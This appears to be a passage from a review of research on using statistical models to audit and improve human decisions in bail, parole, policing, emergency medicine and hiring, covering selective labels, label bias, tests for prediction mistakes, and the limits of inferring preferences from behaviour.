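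*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that much of the work directly comparing risk tools with people uses volunteers recruited online, so studies of real judges matter more. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports another study of real judges, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) adds that such predictions are hard even for experienced judges, because people in general are bad at reasoning with probabilities.

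### Chance differences between hospital shifts

Emergency doctors similarly have to choose whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The tests are expensive and some are invasive, but missing a heart attack can be fatal. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, says that up to 90% of the tests are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain the leading source of malpractice claims.

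In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer examined doctors' decisions about whom to test for a blockage. They trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. Over-testing was easy to confirm because the test results were on file. Doctors had tested many patients with a low predicted risk, and those tests seldom found anything to treat.

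Under-testing was harder to establish, since a patient who never had a test has no result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to untested patients in the weeks after they went home. Those with a high predicted risk went on to have heart attacks, and to die, often enough to suggest that many of them should have had a test. The hospital was therefore over-testing some patients and under-testing others.

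*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows why following up untested patients matters. It concerns models that predict the same condition from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors decide whom to test partly from the ECG and partly from signs the model never receives. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG. Doctors test 100 of them anyway because they look so ill, and 20 turn out to have the condition. Of the 900 untested patients, 9 have it. A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 20% risk for anyone with a normal ECG, but the true figure across all 1,000 is 2.9%. It would list all 900 untested patients as probable mistakes, and nobody could discover that 99% of them don't have the condition without following them up.

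Even a bad outcome in an untested patient doesn't prove that a test would have helped. The patient may have been too frail for treatment, for instance. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived on emergency shifts with different testing rates. Patients don't choose their shift, so similar people got more or less testing by chance. Arriving on a shift with more testing made little difference to patients' health on average, but it reduced deaths among high-risk patients.

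An average can easily hide such a benefit. If extra testing saves 2 in every 100 high-risk patients and nobody else, and 1 patient in 20 is high-risk, it saves only 1 life per 1,000 patients overall. A hospital that saw only the average might decide to cut testing for everyone. Obermeyer instead recommends cutting tests for patients whose risk is predictably low and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients who now go without, which would improve care and cost less.

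Comparisons based on chance assignment can mislead if decision makers differ in accuracy as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) illustrates this with imaginary judges who each hear 1,000 negligence cases, 600 against people who were negligent and 400 against people who were careful. The judge who finds the most people liable, 590, is also the most accurate and wrongly finds only 20 careful people liable, while the judge who finds the fewest liable, 510, wrongly finds 180 careful people liable.

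Suppose that a wrongful finding of liability raises a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%, perhaps because being careful no longer seems worthwhile, and that a correct finding has no effect. Of the 400 careful people, 42 will later be negligent if the accurate judge hears their cases, and 58 if the inaccurate judge does. A researcher who knew only how many people each judge found liable and how many were later negligent would see less negligence after the judge who made more findings, and might conclude, wrongly in this example, that liability makes people careful. The hospital comparison may have the same weakness, because doctors on shifts that test more may also be better at choosing whom to test.

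### Following the people a parole board refused

Selective labels are a bigger problem in parole, where boards refuse most candidates. In their New York study, Laqueur and Copus could learn only from the roughly one in five candidates whom the board had released. They used 91 features, mostly about the person's sentence and criminal history, to predict any arrest, and arrest for a violent felony, within three years of release. They couldn't use contraction because the data didn't identify the commissioners.

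The people the board refused had predicted risks much like those of the people it released. Taken at face value, this means the board paid little attention to risk. But the refused group might have been more dangerous in ways the data didn't show, so Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of this in three places.

One test uses the 3,642 people whom the board refused to release and then heard again before the end of 2015. A model of the board's decisions gave them an average chance of release of 20% at the hearing where they were refused. If facts hidden from the model had been counting against them, far fewer should have been granted release at the next hearing, perhaps 5%, but 24% were. This suggests that hidden facts were not counting against them, but the evidence is not strong, because the second hearing usually came two years later and people may have improved in between.

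Better evidence came from 6,784 people whom the board refused but who later left prison because their sentences ran out. The model had not been trained on data from this group, so their arrests were a direct test of its predictions. It was accurate for arrests in general but too low for violent felonies, where it predicted a rate of 9% and the actual rate was 11.7%, or 30% higher. These people had typically spent another nine months in prison after their last hearing, but their average age was 38, so the extra time is unlikely to have changed them much. The test leaves out people whose sentences have no maximum, such as 15 years to life, because they can't leave prison this way. They made up more than a quarter of those the board released.

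The remaining check used a sudden rise in the board's release rate, from about 20% in 2012–2015 to 31% in 2017, after bad publicity and the appointment of six new commissioners. The candidates stayed much the same, so many of the people released in 2017 would have been denied release a few years earlier. The model predicted that 15% of the 2017 group would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the additional people released, roughly a third of the group, accounted for the whole difference, their true risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

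To be safe, Laqueur and Copus also calculated what would follow if everyone the board refused were twice as risky as predicted, a much larger error than either discrepancy. Even then, the board could have raised its release rate from 20% to 49% without raising the arrest rate. If the predictions were exactly right, it could have released 80%. Alternatively, it could have released the same number of people but chosen lower-risk ones, roughly halving the arrest rates for any crime and for violent felonies.

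The arrest rate here is the share of released people who are arrested, so releasing more people means more arrests even if the rate stays the same. At the 2015 rate of 33%, a board with 1,000 candidates would see 66 arrests if it released 200 people and about 162 if it released 490. Some of the additional arrests would have happened later anyway, when sentences ran out. In the bail study, the same rate does mean the same number of missed court dates for a given group of defendants, because Kleinberg and his co-authors divided by all defendants, including those in jail.

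The board seems to have based its decisions partly on how serious the original crime was. Among people it released after a conviction for second-degree murder, about 1% were later arrested for a violent offence, against almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that cared only about safety would have released more of the murderers and fewer of the burglars. Laqueur and Copus can't tell whether commissioners wanted to punish the worst crimes, feared bad publicity if a murderer killed again, or couldn't judge risk. The last is clearly a mistake in prediction, but the first two are mistakes only if risk should decide parole.

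Kleinberg and his co-authors had simulated a rule to help judges apply something like it. Laqueur and Copus wanted only to diagnose the board's decisions, though they thought their results made it more urgent to reform the board's legal criteria so that decisions depended on current risk. They also asked whether the parole system was worth keeping. They predicted that if the board had released everyone, 35% would have been arrested, compared with 31% of the people it actually released, and 8% would have been arrested for a violent crime, compared with 6.9%. On those figures, the hearings kept thousands of people in prison for a small gain in safety.

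### Street stops that were unlikely to find a weapon

The outcome of a police stop is known sooner than the outcome of parole, because an officer who stops someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon usually finds out within minutes whether they have one. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff used records of such stops in New York City to estimate, from what was known beforehand, how likely each one was to turn up a weapon. Laqueur and Copus cite their findings that 43% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of turning up a weapon, and that officers could have recovered half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the best odds.

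These probabilities matter more than whether a particular search succeeded. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and a stop can meet that standard even if the person turns out to be unarmed. But it is hard to call a suspicion reasonable when officers find a weapon in fewer than one in a hundred similar stops. Goel, Rao and Shroff also found that Black and Hispanic people were more likely than white people to be stopped when the odds were this low.

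They recommended that officers make far fewer stops and choose them with a simple points system, based on a few signs such as a suspicious object, that an officer could work out on the street. Unlike a warning on a judge's screen, this system needs no software when the officer is deciding. The selective labels problem remains, because the police have no record of weapons carried by people they never stopped. The study could therefore identify pointless stops but not the armed people whom officers let walk past. By contrast, the hospital could look for patients it had missed because many of them came back.

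## When does a model's disagreement with a decision maker not show a mistake?

A decision can conflict with a model's prediction without being a mistake. The decision maker may have known something that isn't in the data, or may have been right to pursue an aim that the model leaves out. The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters, as an arrest is of a crime. An auditor has to rule out all of these explanations before calling the decision a mistake, which requires some assumption about what the decision was supposed to achieve.

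### A judge who jails the safer defendant

Suppose a bail judge thinks that releasing someone who misses court is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have turned up. By the same arithmetic as for heart tests, she should jail anyone with a risk above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A colleague who thinks it is only one and a half times as bad should jail anyone with a risk above 40%. They will disagree about every defendant whose risk is between 20% and 40%. Even a perfect prediction of risk couldn't show which judge is right, because they disagree about values rather than facts.

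Suppose a judge jails people with a 20% risk of missing court and releases people with a 30% risk. Jailing the first group implies a threshold of 20% or lower, and releasing the second implies a threshold of 30% or higher, so no single threshold explains both decisions. If missed court dates are what matters, and the court records them accurately, then she has information the model lacks, has another aim or is making a mistake.

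Hidden information could clear her completely. Suppose her threshold is 25%, and she can tell from how defendants behave in court, and from who has come to support them, which ones are reliable:

| Predicted risk | What the judge sees in court | Defendants | True risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reassuring | 50 | 5% | Release |
| 20% | Worrying | 50 | 35% | Jail |
| 30% | Reassuring | 50 | 10% | Release |
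| 30% | Worrying | 50 | 50% | Jail |

Every decision is correct by the judge's threshold, even though she jailed 50 people with a predicted 20% risk of missing court and released 50 with a predicted 30% risk. Only 10% of the people she released from the 30% group would miss court, so the outcomes would support her decisions, unlike the outcomes in the New York bail study.

The judge may also have another aim. She may think jail does more harm to the young, and so jail defendants under 25 only when their predicted risk is at least 35%, but everyone else at 20%. If the people she released at 30% were all young and the people she jailed at 20% were all older, her decisions are consistent. But an aim can explain a decision without justifying it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* finds that judges use risk scores in light of legal, bureaucratic and political concerns. A legal duty may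 justify a decision that seems inconsistent with the prediction, but fear of bad publicity usually doesn't.

Doctors' aims could explain some of their decisions about heart tests. A hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to test too many people, and one that has to save money has a reason to test too few. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors made both errors at once, which incentives alone can't easily explain. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

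### When the records measure the wrong thing

A court knows whether a defendant turned up. Nobody has a full record of who committed crimes, so models of crime usually predict arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose that two areas have equal numbers of offenders, who offend every year, but that police in one area catch far more of them:

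| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who offend every year | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that an offender is arrested in a given year | 80% | 20% |
| Residents with no arrest last year | 600 | 900 |
| Offenders among them | 100 (17%) | 400 (44%) |
| Arrests among them this year | 80 (13%) | 80 (9%) |

Among people with no arrest last year, those in the heavily policed area are less likely to be offenders, because the police there would probably have caught an offender. Yet they are more likely to be arrested this year. A judge who treated them as the safer group would be right about crime, but an auditor using a model that predicts arrests would conclude that she had ranked the two groups wrongly.

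Giving the model more information can make this worse. Without data on where people lived, the model would predict an 11% chance of arrest for everyone in the table with no arrest last year, which at least doesn't put the groups in the wrong order. Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors prove that, for a certain class of models, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the real outcome if the feature is linked to more arrests but less crime among people who are otherwise alike. Applying this rule requires an assumption about crimes that nobody recorded. When they tried it on 25,918 felony cases, they used real arrests but had to simulate the offences.

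Illness can be just as hard to measure. Obermeyer asks what a model of heart attacks actually predicts. It might be a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a pattern on an ECG, but neither is the blockage itself. *Lost in Thought* (2017), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a hypothetical, highly accurate algorithm that learns to predict strokes from routine hospital records. A stroke appears in those records only if the patient comes to hospital and a doctor recognises it. If doctors often miss strokes in young women, for example, the model will underestimate these women's risk, and a doctor who rightly orders a brain scan for one of them will seem to be wasting it.

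The diagnosis in this example records what a doctor concluded, so it is partly a decision label even though it looks like an outcome label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warn in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that imperfect measurements like this can lead models to reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

### Rambachan's test for judges

Some patterns of decisions are so inconsistent that neither hidden information nor a plausible aim could explain them. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows how to find them. It starts by assuming that a judge estimates risk accurately, may know things that the data leave out, and makes whichever decision best serves her aims. If her decisions contradict these assumptions, she is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

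The test requires the researcher to list the recorded characteristics, such as age, that may change how much the judge minds each kind of error. It assumes that everything else, including what only the judge can see, may affect her estimate of the risk but not her threshold. Rambachan proves that without such a limit the test could almost never find a mistake, because the judge might have a separate threshold for every kind of defendant.

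The researcher also needs an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court. Without one, the researcher can't rule out that the judge foresaw exactly who would miss court and jailed only them. New York assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so the researcher can get the limit from the decisions of lenient judges.

In a hypothetical example of the test, all the defendants are alike in every characteristic on the researcher's list, and a model divides them into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group.

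- **Lower-risk group.** The judge hears 100 cases. She releases 60 people, of whom 7 miss court, and jails 40. A lenient judge hears 100 similar cases, releases 95 people, of whom 12 miss court, and jails 5. Even if all 5 would have missed court, the total for 100 such people is at most 17. Subtracting the 7 whom the stricter judge released leaves at most 10 among the 40 she jailed, or 25%.
- **Higher-risk group.** The judge hears 100 cases and releases 50 people, of whom 15 miss court, or 30%.

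If she estimated risk accurately, everyone she released had a risk at or below her threshold, so their average risk was too, and the threshold must be at least 30%. Everyone she jailed had a risk at or above the threshold, so it can be at most 25%. These can't both be true, whatever she learned in the courtroom. She could have reduced missed court dates by jailing some of the people she released from the higher-risk group and releasing as many of those she jailed from the lower-risk group.

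Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Each had heard at least 5,000. The earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues had mostly pooled judges, which meant assuming that they shared the same aims and the same kind of hidden information. Rambachan tested each judge separately and so didn't need to assume this. The results depended only modestly on which characteristics could change a judge's threshold:

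| What may change the threshold | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 (32%) |

Testing 25 faultless judges at the usual statistical standard would flag about one by chance, and these figures correct for that. Without the correction, about half the judges failed. The published estimate of 20% is a minimum because a judge can make many mistakes without producing a contradiction provable from the data.

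Passing the test also doesn't mean that a judge's decisions were right. A judge could predict risk perfectly and still break the law by jailing Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. If race is on the list, she can pass because the test treats the discrimination as one of her aims.

The judges who failed treated the safest and the riskiest defendants too much alike. Their largest contradictions all involved the safest or riskiest fifth of defendants, and Rambachan found no contradictions in the middle. An algorithm that replaced these judges only at the extremes did at least as well as they did, however heavily Rambachan weighted needless detention against missed court dates. Replacing them in every case did worse under some weightings, possibly because the judges knew useful things about defendants in the middle. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the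 extremes.

The weakest assumption is that unrecorded facts affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as a possible exception. A single parent who can't find childcare may be more likely to miss court, and jailing that parent may also do more harm. A judge who released such parents at a 30% risk of missing court while jailing other people at 25% could fail the test without making a mistake. The results also describe an older system, since New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019.

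### What people do and what they would endorse

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a related difficulty for models that learn from human choices. People often act in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, so a model that predicts their behaviour perfectly may still be wrong about what they want or believe. The name comes from problems in science where researchers have to work out the thing of interest from indirect measurements. A submarine's sonar, for example, measures only how long echoes take to return, and the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances.

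Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos but can't stop eating them once a bag is open, so they buy only a few small bags. The pantry records that every bag gets eaten and orders more and bigger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

The same thing can happen with expert decisions. A hospital that trains a model on radiologists' reports probably wants the model to learn their expertise, but some of those reports were written at the end of a long shift, when errors may be as much as 25% more common. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithms that automate medical judgements typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

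A model can average out some errors, since different radiologists are tired on different days, but errors that most people share remain. For example, baseball's rules define the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires enforce is closer to an oval, shorter and wider than the real one. A model trained on their calls would learn the oval. If an auditor used it to look for bad calls, it would flag an umpire who correctly called a strike in the corner of the rectangle.

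Hurried choices may also be more prejudiced than careful ones. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which the News Feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users, even though users said they valued both equally. The feature that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In an experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

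Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, then using the answers to correct a model that covers everyone. A parole board could similarly have commissioners reread 300 old cases without time pressure and without knowing the original decisions. If their new decisions differed from the originals mostly for hearings held late in the day, analysts could trust other late refusals less. Such corrections will be imperfect, but even knowing which decisions don't reliably reflect people's views would help.

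### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from errors

Asking people for their considered views adds information that isn't in their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that inferring preferences always requires some information beyond behaviour. They explain behaviour, which is all an observer sees, using a reward function (what an agent wants) and a planner (how the agent turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes).

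For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet instead of giving up the hand. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. Both explanations fit her call, even though they give her opposite aims. If she were a computer program, someone who knew what the symbols in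 her code stood for might be able to tell which explanation is right by reading it. Watching a person play other hands would also help in practice, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people behave.

A bail judge's decisions can also be consistent with different goals. Suppose she releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below 25% and jails everyone else. She may want defendants to come to court and be good at choosing whom to release. She may want them to miss court and be getting every decision backwards. Or she may want only to make these exact decisions, in which case she never makes a mistake. Outcome data wouldn't show which goal she has either, because a missed court date doesn't reveal whether she wanted it.

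Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a decision maker's behaviour doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express the explanation. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does adds almost nothing to that description. The explanation that she gets everything backwards is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses both her aims and her reasoning.

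A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen influence them when they are offered goods for sale, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it, and their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that we can't identify what someone wants from simplicity alone.

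They conclude that people who judge others' rationality must be relying on "normative assumptions", beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Rambachan's test makes several such assumptions, including that judges dislike both missed court dates and needless detention, which rules out a judge who wants people to miss court. It also limits which characteristics can change a judge's threshold.

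### Where a standard can come from

Calling a past decision wrong always requires a normative assumption from outside the data. Auditors of public decisions have an easier task than someone trying to discover a stranger's wishes. An auditor reviewing a judge's decisions, for example, needs to know what the judge was supposed to aim for rather than what she wanted, and that aim may be written down.

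Rambachan notes that legal or social limits can determine which characteristics should be allowed to affect a judge's aims. In the years Rambachan studied, New York's judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so an auditor applying that law would not accept leniency towards the young as an excuse. But such a law may not specify how much risk is too much. California's parole law is even vaguer, with a standard of "unreasonable risk" and fifteen factors to weigh. Where the law allows several reasonable thresholds, an auditor can call a decision wrong only if it would be wrong under all of them.

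An institution's stated aims can help show whether a disagreement reflects a mistake. If a hospital's own guidelines recommend a heart test for anyone with a risk above 2%, sending a patient with a 5% risk home untested needs an explanation. Parole commissioners also have to give reasons for their decisions. If a commissioner refuses a man parole because he hasn't finished a rehabilitation course, but regularly grants it to similar people who haven't finished one either, the refusal conflicts with her own practice. Stated reasons call for some caution, though, because people may think of them after deciding.

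The remaining source is the decision maker's own considered view, which an auditor can seek by asking her to decide the case again without hurrying. Considered views can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Asking her more than once would show how firm her view is, though a firm view may also be prejudiced. The librarian choosing novels for a window display can largely settle what counts as a mistake, but a parole commissioner can't make an unlawful refusal correct by standing by it.

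A decision maker's own standard will sometimes conflict with the law. A New York judge might believe, after long reflection, that young defendants deserve a higher threshold for detention, while the law required her to consider only whether they would come to court. An auditor who calls her decisions mistaken should say that they were mistakes under the law, since they may not have been mistakes by her own standard.

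### Mistakes under many different aims

The need for an assumption doesn't make every judgement of error arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many of the assumptions, such as that bail judges aren't trying to make defendants miss court.

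Some decisions are wrong under almost any aim. If a commissioner refused parole only because a drug test falsely showed opiates, it hardly matters whether she cared most about safety, punishment or rehabilitation. Similarly, the bail rule that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people. Anyone who cares only about those two outcomes should prefer that result, however they weigh them.

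When aims matter, researchers can repeat the analysis under several of them. Rambachan and Ludwig changed the outcome from missing court to either missing court or being arrested again, and at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they let judges care separately about missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime, at least 20% still failed. They also dropped the comparison with lenient judges and instead assumed that the risk of jailed defendants was at most some multiple of the risk of released ones. A large share of judges failed under a range of multiples, so the finding doesn't depend on one way of filling in the missing outcomes.

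Such checks cover only the aims that researchers think of. All of them would miss the single parent without childcare, because the data contain no information about family. If auditors publish the list of aims they allowed for, judges and defence lawyers can point out what is missing.

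## Can a model trained on flawed decisions make better ones?

A hospital can learn from an audit that it has been testing the wrong patients, but it still has to choose whom to test next. A model that copies its doctors will repeat the errors they share, as the admissions program at St George's did. But old records may also show what happened to people after the decisions, what patients reported about themselves, or how an unlikely candidate did after an inconsistent recruiter advanced them. Developers have tried several ways of using this information to build models that make better decisions than the original decision-makers.

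### Changing the label

Many American health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected the top 3% for extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

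The program didn't use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The scores didn't reflect this difference because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, difficulty getting time off work, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Cost therefore partly reflects earlier decisions about who gets care.

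To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital couldn't do this in practice, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the program was trying to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the same kind of records, changing only the label:

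| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the programme exists to save money. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to combine predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. A model that predicts illness may still be biased, because some illnesses go undiagnosed.

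Pierson and colleagues (2021) changed the label in a different way, by using patients' own reports of pain. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, so it could use only what was visible in the image, even if stress also affected the pain.

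They tested the network on 1,295 new patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients' pain. The gap was 9.7 points among patients given the same grade by radiologists and 6.1 among those given the same score by the network. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%, which suggests that much of the unexplained pain came from the knee.

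The network predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial group, which it couldn't have done just by recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. It accounted for much less of the gap when the researchers removed Black patients from the training data, so the choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label.

Pierson and colleagues couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, though the standard grade explained just 10%. Using the score to decide eligibility for knee replacement would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify, from 11% to 22%. Only a trial could show whether surgery would help those patients.

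A network trained to copy the radiologists' grades would have accounted for no more than about 9% of the gap, however accurately it copied them. Obermeyer complains that medical AI is widely trained on doctors' judgements instead of a measurement of the disease.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that even a model trained on a poor label can correct some bias if the old decisions were noisy enough. An inconsistent recruiter sometimes interviews people whom a consistently biased one would reject, and the records then include how those people did.

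In Cowgill's mathematical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. A type 1 candidate would pass the interview with probability *p*₁, and a type 0 candidate with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter is biased towards type 0 but, because of chance influences such as the weather, chooses type 1 in a share *q* of cases, at most half. An engineer then trains an algorithm on records that mark candidates who received an offer as 1 and everyone else as 0, so candidates who were never interviewed look the same as those who failed.

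In these records, the success rate is *qp*₁ for type 1 and (1 − *q*)*p*₀ for type 0. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher rate, so it picks type 1 only if *qp*₁ > (1 − *q*)*p*₀, which rearranges to *q* > *p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁). If *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₀ is 0.3, the recruiter has to choose type 1 more than a third of the time:

| How often the recruiter picks type 1 | Recorded success, type 1 | Recorded success, type 0 | Algorithm's choice | Recruiter's picks who pass | Algorithm's picks who pass |
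|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.30 | Type 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | Type 0 | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 | Type 1 | 42% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Type 1 | 45% | 60% |

If the recruiter picks type 1 only 20% of the time, the algorithm makes things worse, because it removes the random exceptions that gave better candidates a chance. At 40% it overcomes the bias but still underrates type 1, estimating their success at 1.3 times that of type 0 when the true ratio is 2. This underestimate would matter if the algorithm also had to weigh type against other qualifications. When the gap between the two types is larger, the algorithm can overcome the bias with less noise in the recruiter's choices. With pass rates of 0.9 for type 1 and 0.1 for type 0, the recruiter would have to choose type 1 only a little more than 10% of the time.

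An algorithm fits the records best when the recruiter is perfectly consistent, but then the firm can learn nothing from it. A firm that rejects algorithms because they predict its past decisions poorly may therefore reject the ones that could most improve on those decisions. But noise in choosing whom to interview can't make up for serious bias in the interviews. In the example, if interviewers failed more than half of the type 1 candidates who deserved to pass, the algorithm would never prefer type 1, however noisy the recruiter was.

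The condition is this strict partly because the label doesn't show who had an interview. If the records did, the engineer could compare pass rates among those people and find 0.6 and 0.3, even with a recruiter who picked type 1 only 20% of the time. This works if the exceptions were random. A recruiter who made exceptions only for the most impressive type 1 candidates would make the whole type look better than it is. Cowgill's model rules this out by assuming that recruiters know nothing useful that the records omit.

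Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. When the algorithm approved new applicants, the company automatically gave a random group of them an interview and left the rest to its usual screeners. Interviewers didn't know how a candidate had been chosen.

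Candidates the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those both approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined wrote more code. The gains came from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

The experiment is good evidence that this algorithm chose better than these screeners, at least by the firm's own standards. The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker. Cowgill reports that the benefits were largest for candidates whom recruiters had seldom chosen and had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is blank in the 2020 draft. Cowgill's November 2023 CV still lists the study as a working paper.

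Cowgill warns against judging an algorithm by its weights alone. An algorithm that marks applicants down for inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters it replaces marked them down more heavily.

### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

A firm can learn about unusual applicants by choosing to interview some of them, without relying on its recruiters' inconsistency. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try one he knows little about (exploration). Ordinary hiring models only exploit. If a firm has interviewed few people from a certain background, the model has little evidence that they would do well, so it may keep rejecting them and never gain more evidence.

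Li and colleagues' alternative ranks applicants by an upper confidence bound, which is an estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. For instance, a firm might have hired 20% of its interviewees from each of two backgrounds, after interviewing 1,000 people from the first and only 20 from the second. If the bonus is two standard errors, a common measure of the uncertainty in an estimate, the upper bounds are about 23% and 38%, so the firm would interview applicants from the second background first. If it interviewed 200 more of them and still hired 20%, their upper bound would fall to about 25%, removing most of their advantage.

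The researchers tested both kinds of model on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Both models predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
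| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected far more people whom the company would hire than the recruiters did, but the ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share of those selected by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the ordinary model. It had no diversity target, and a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

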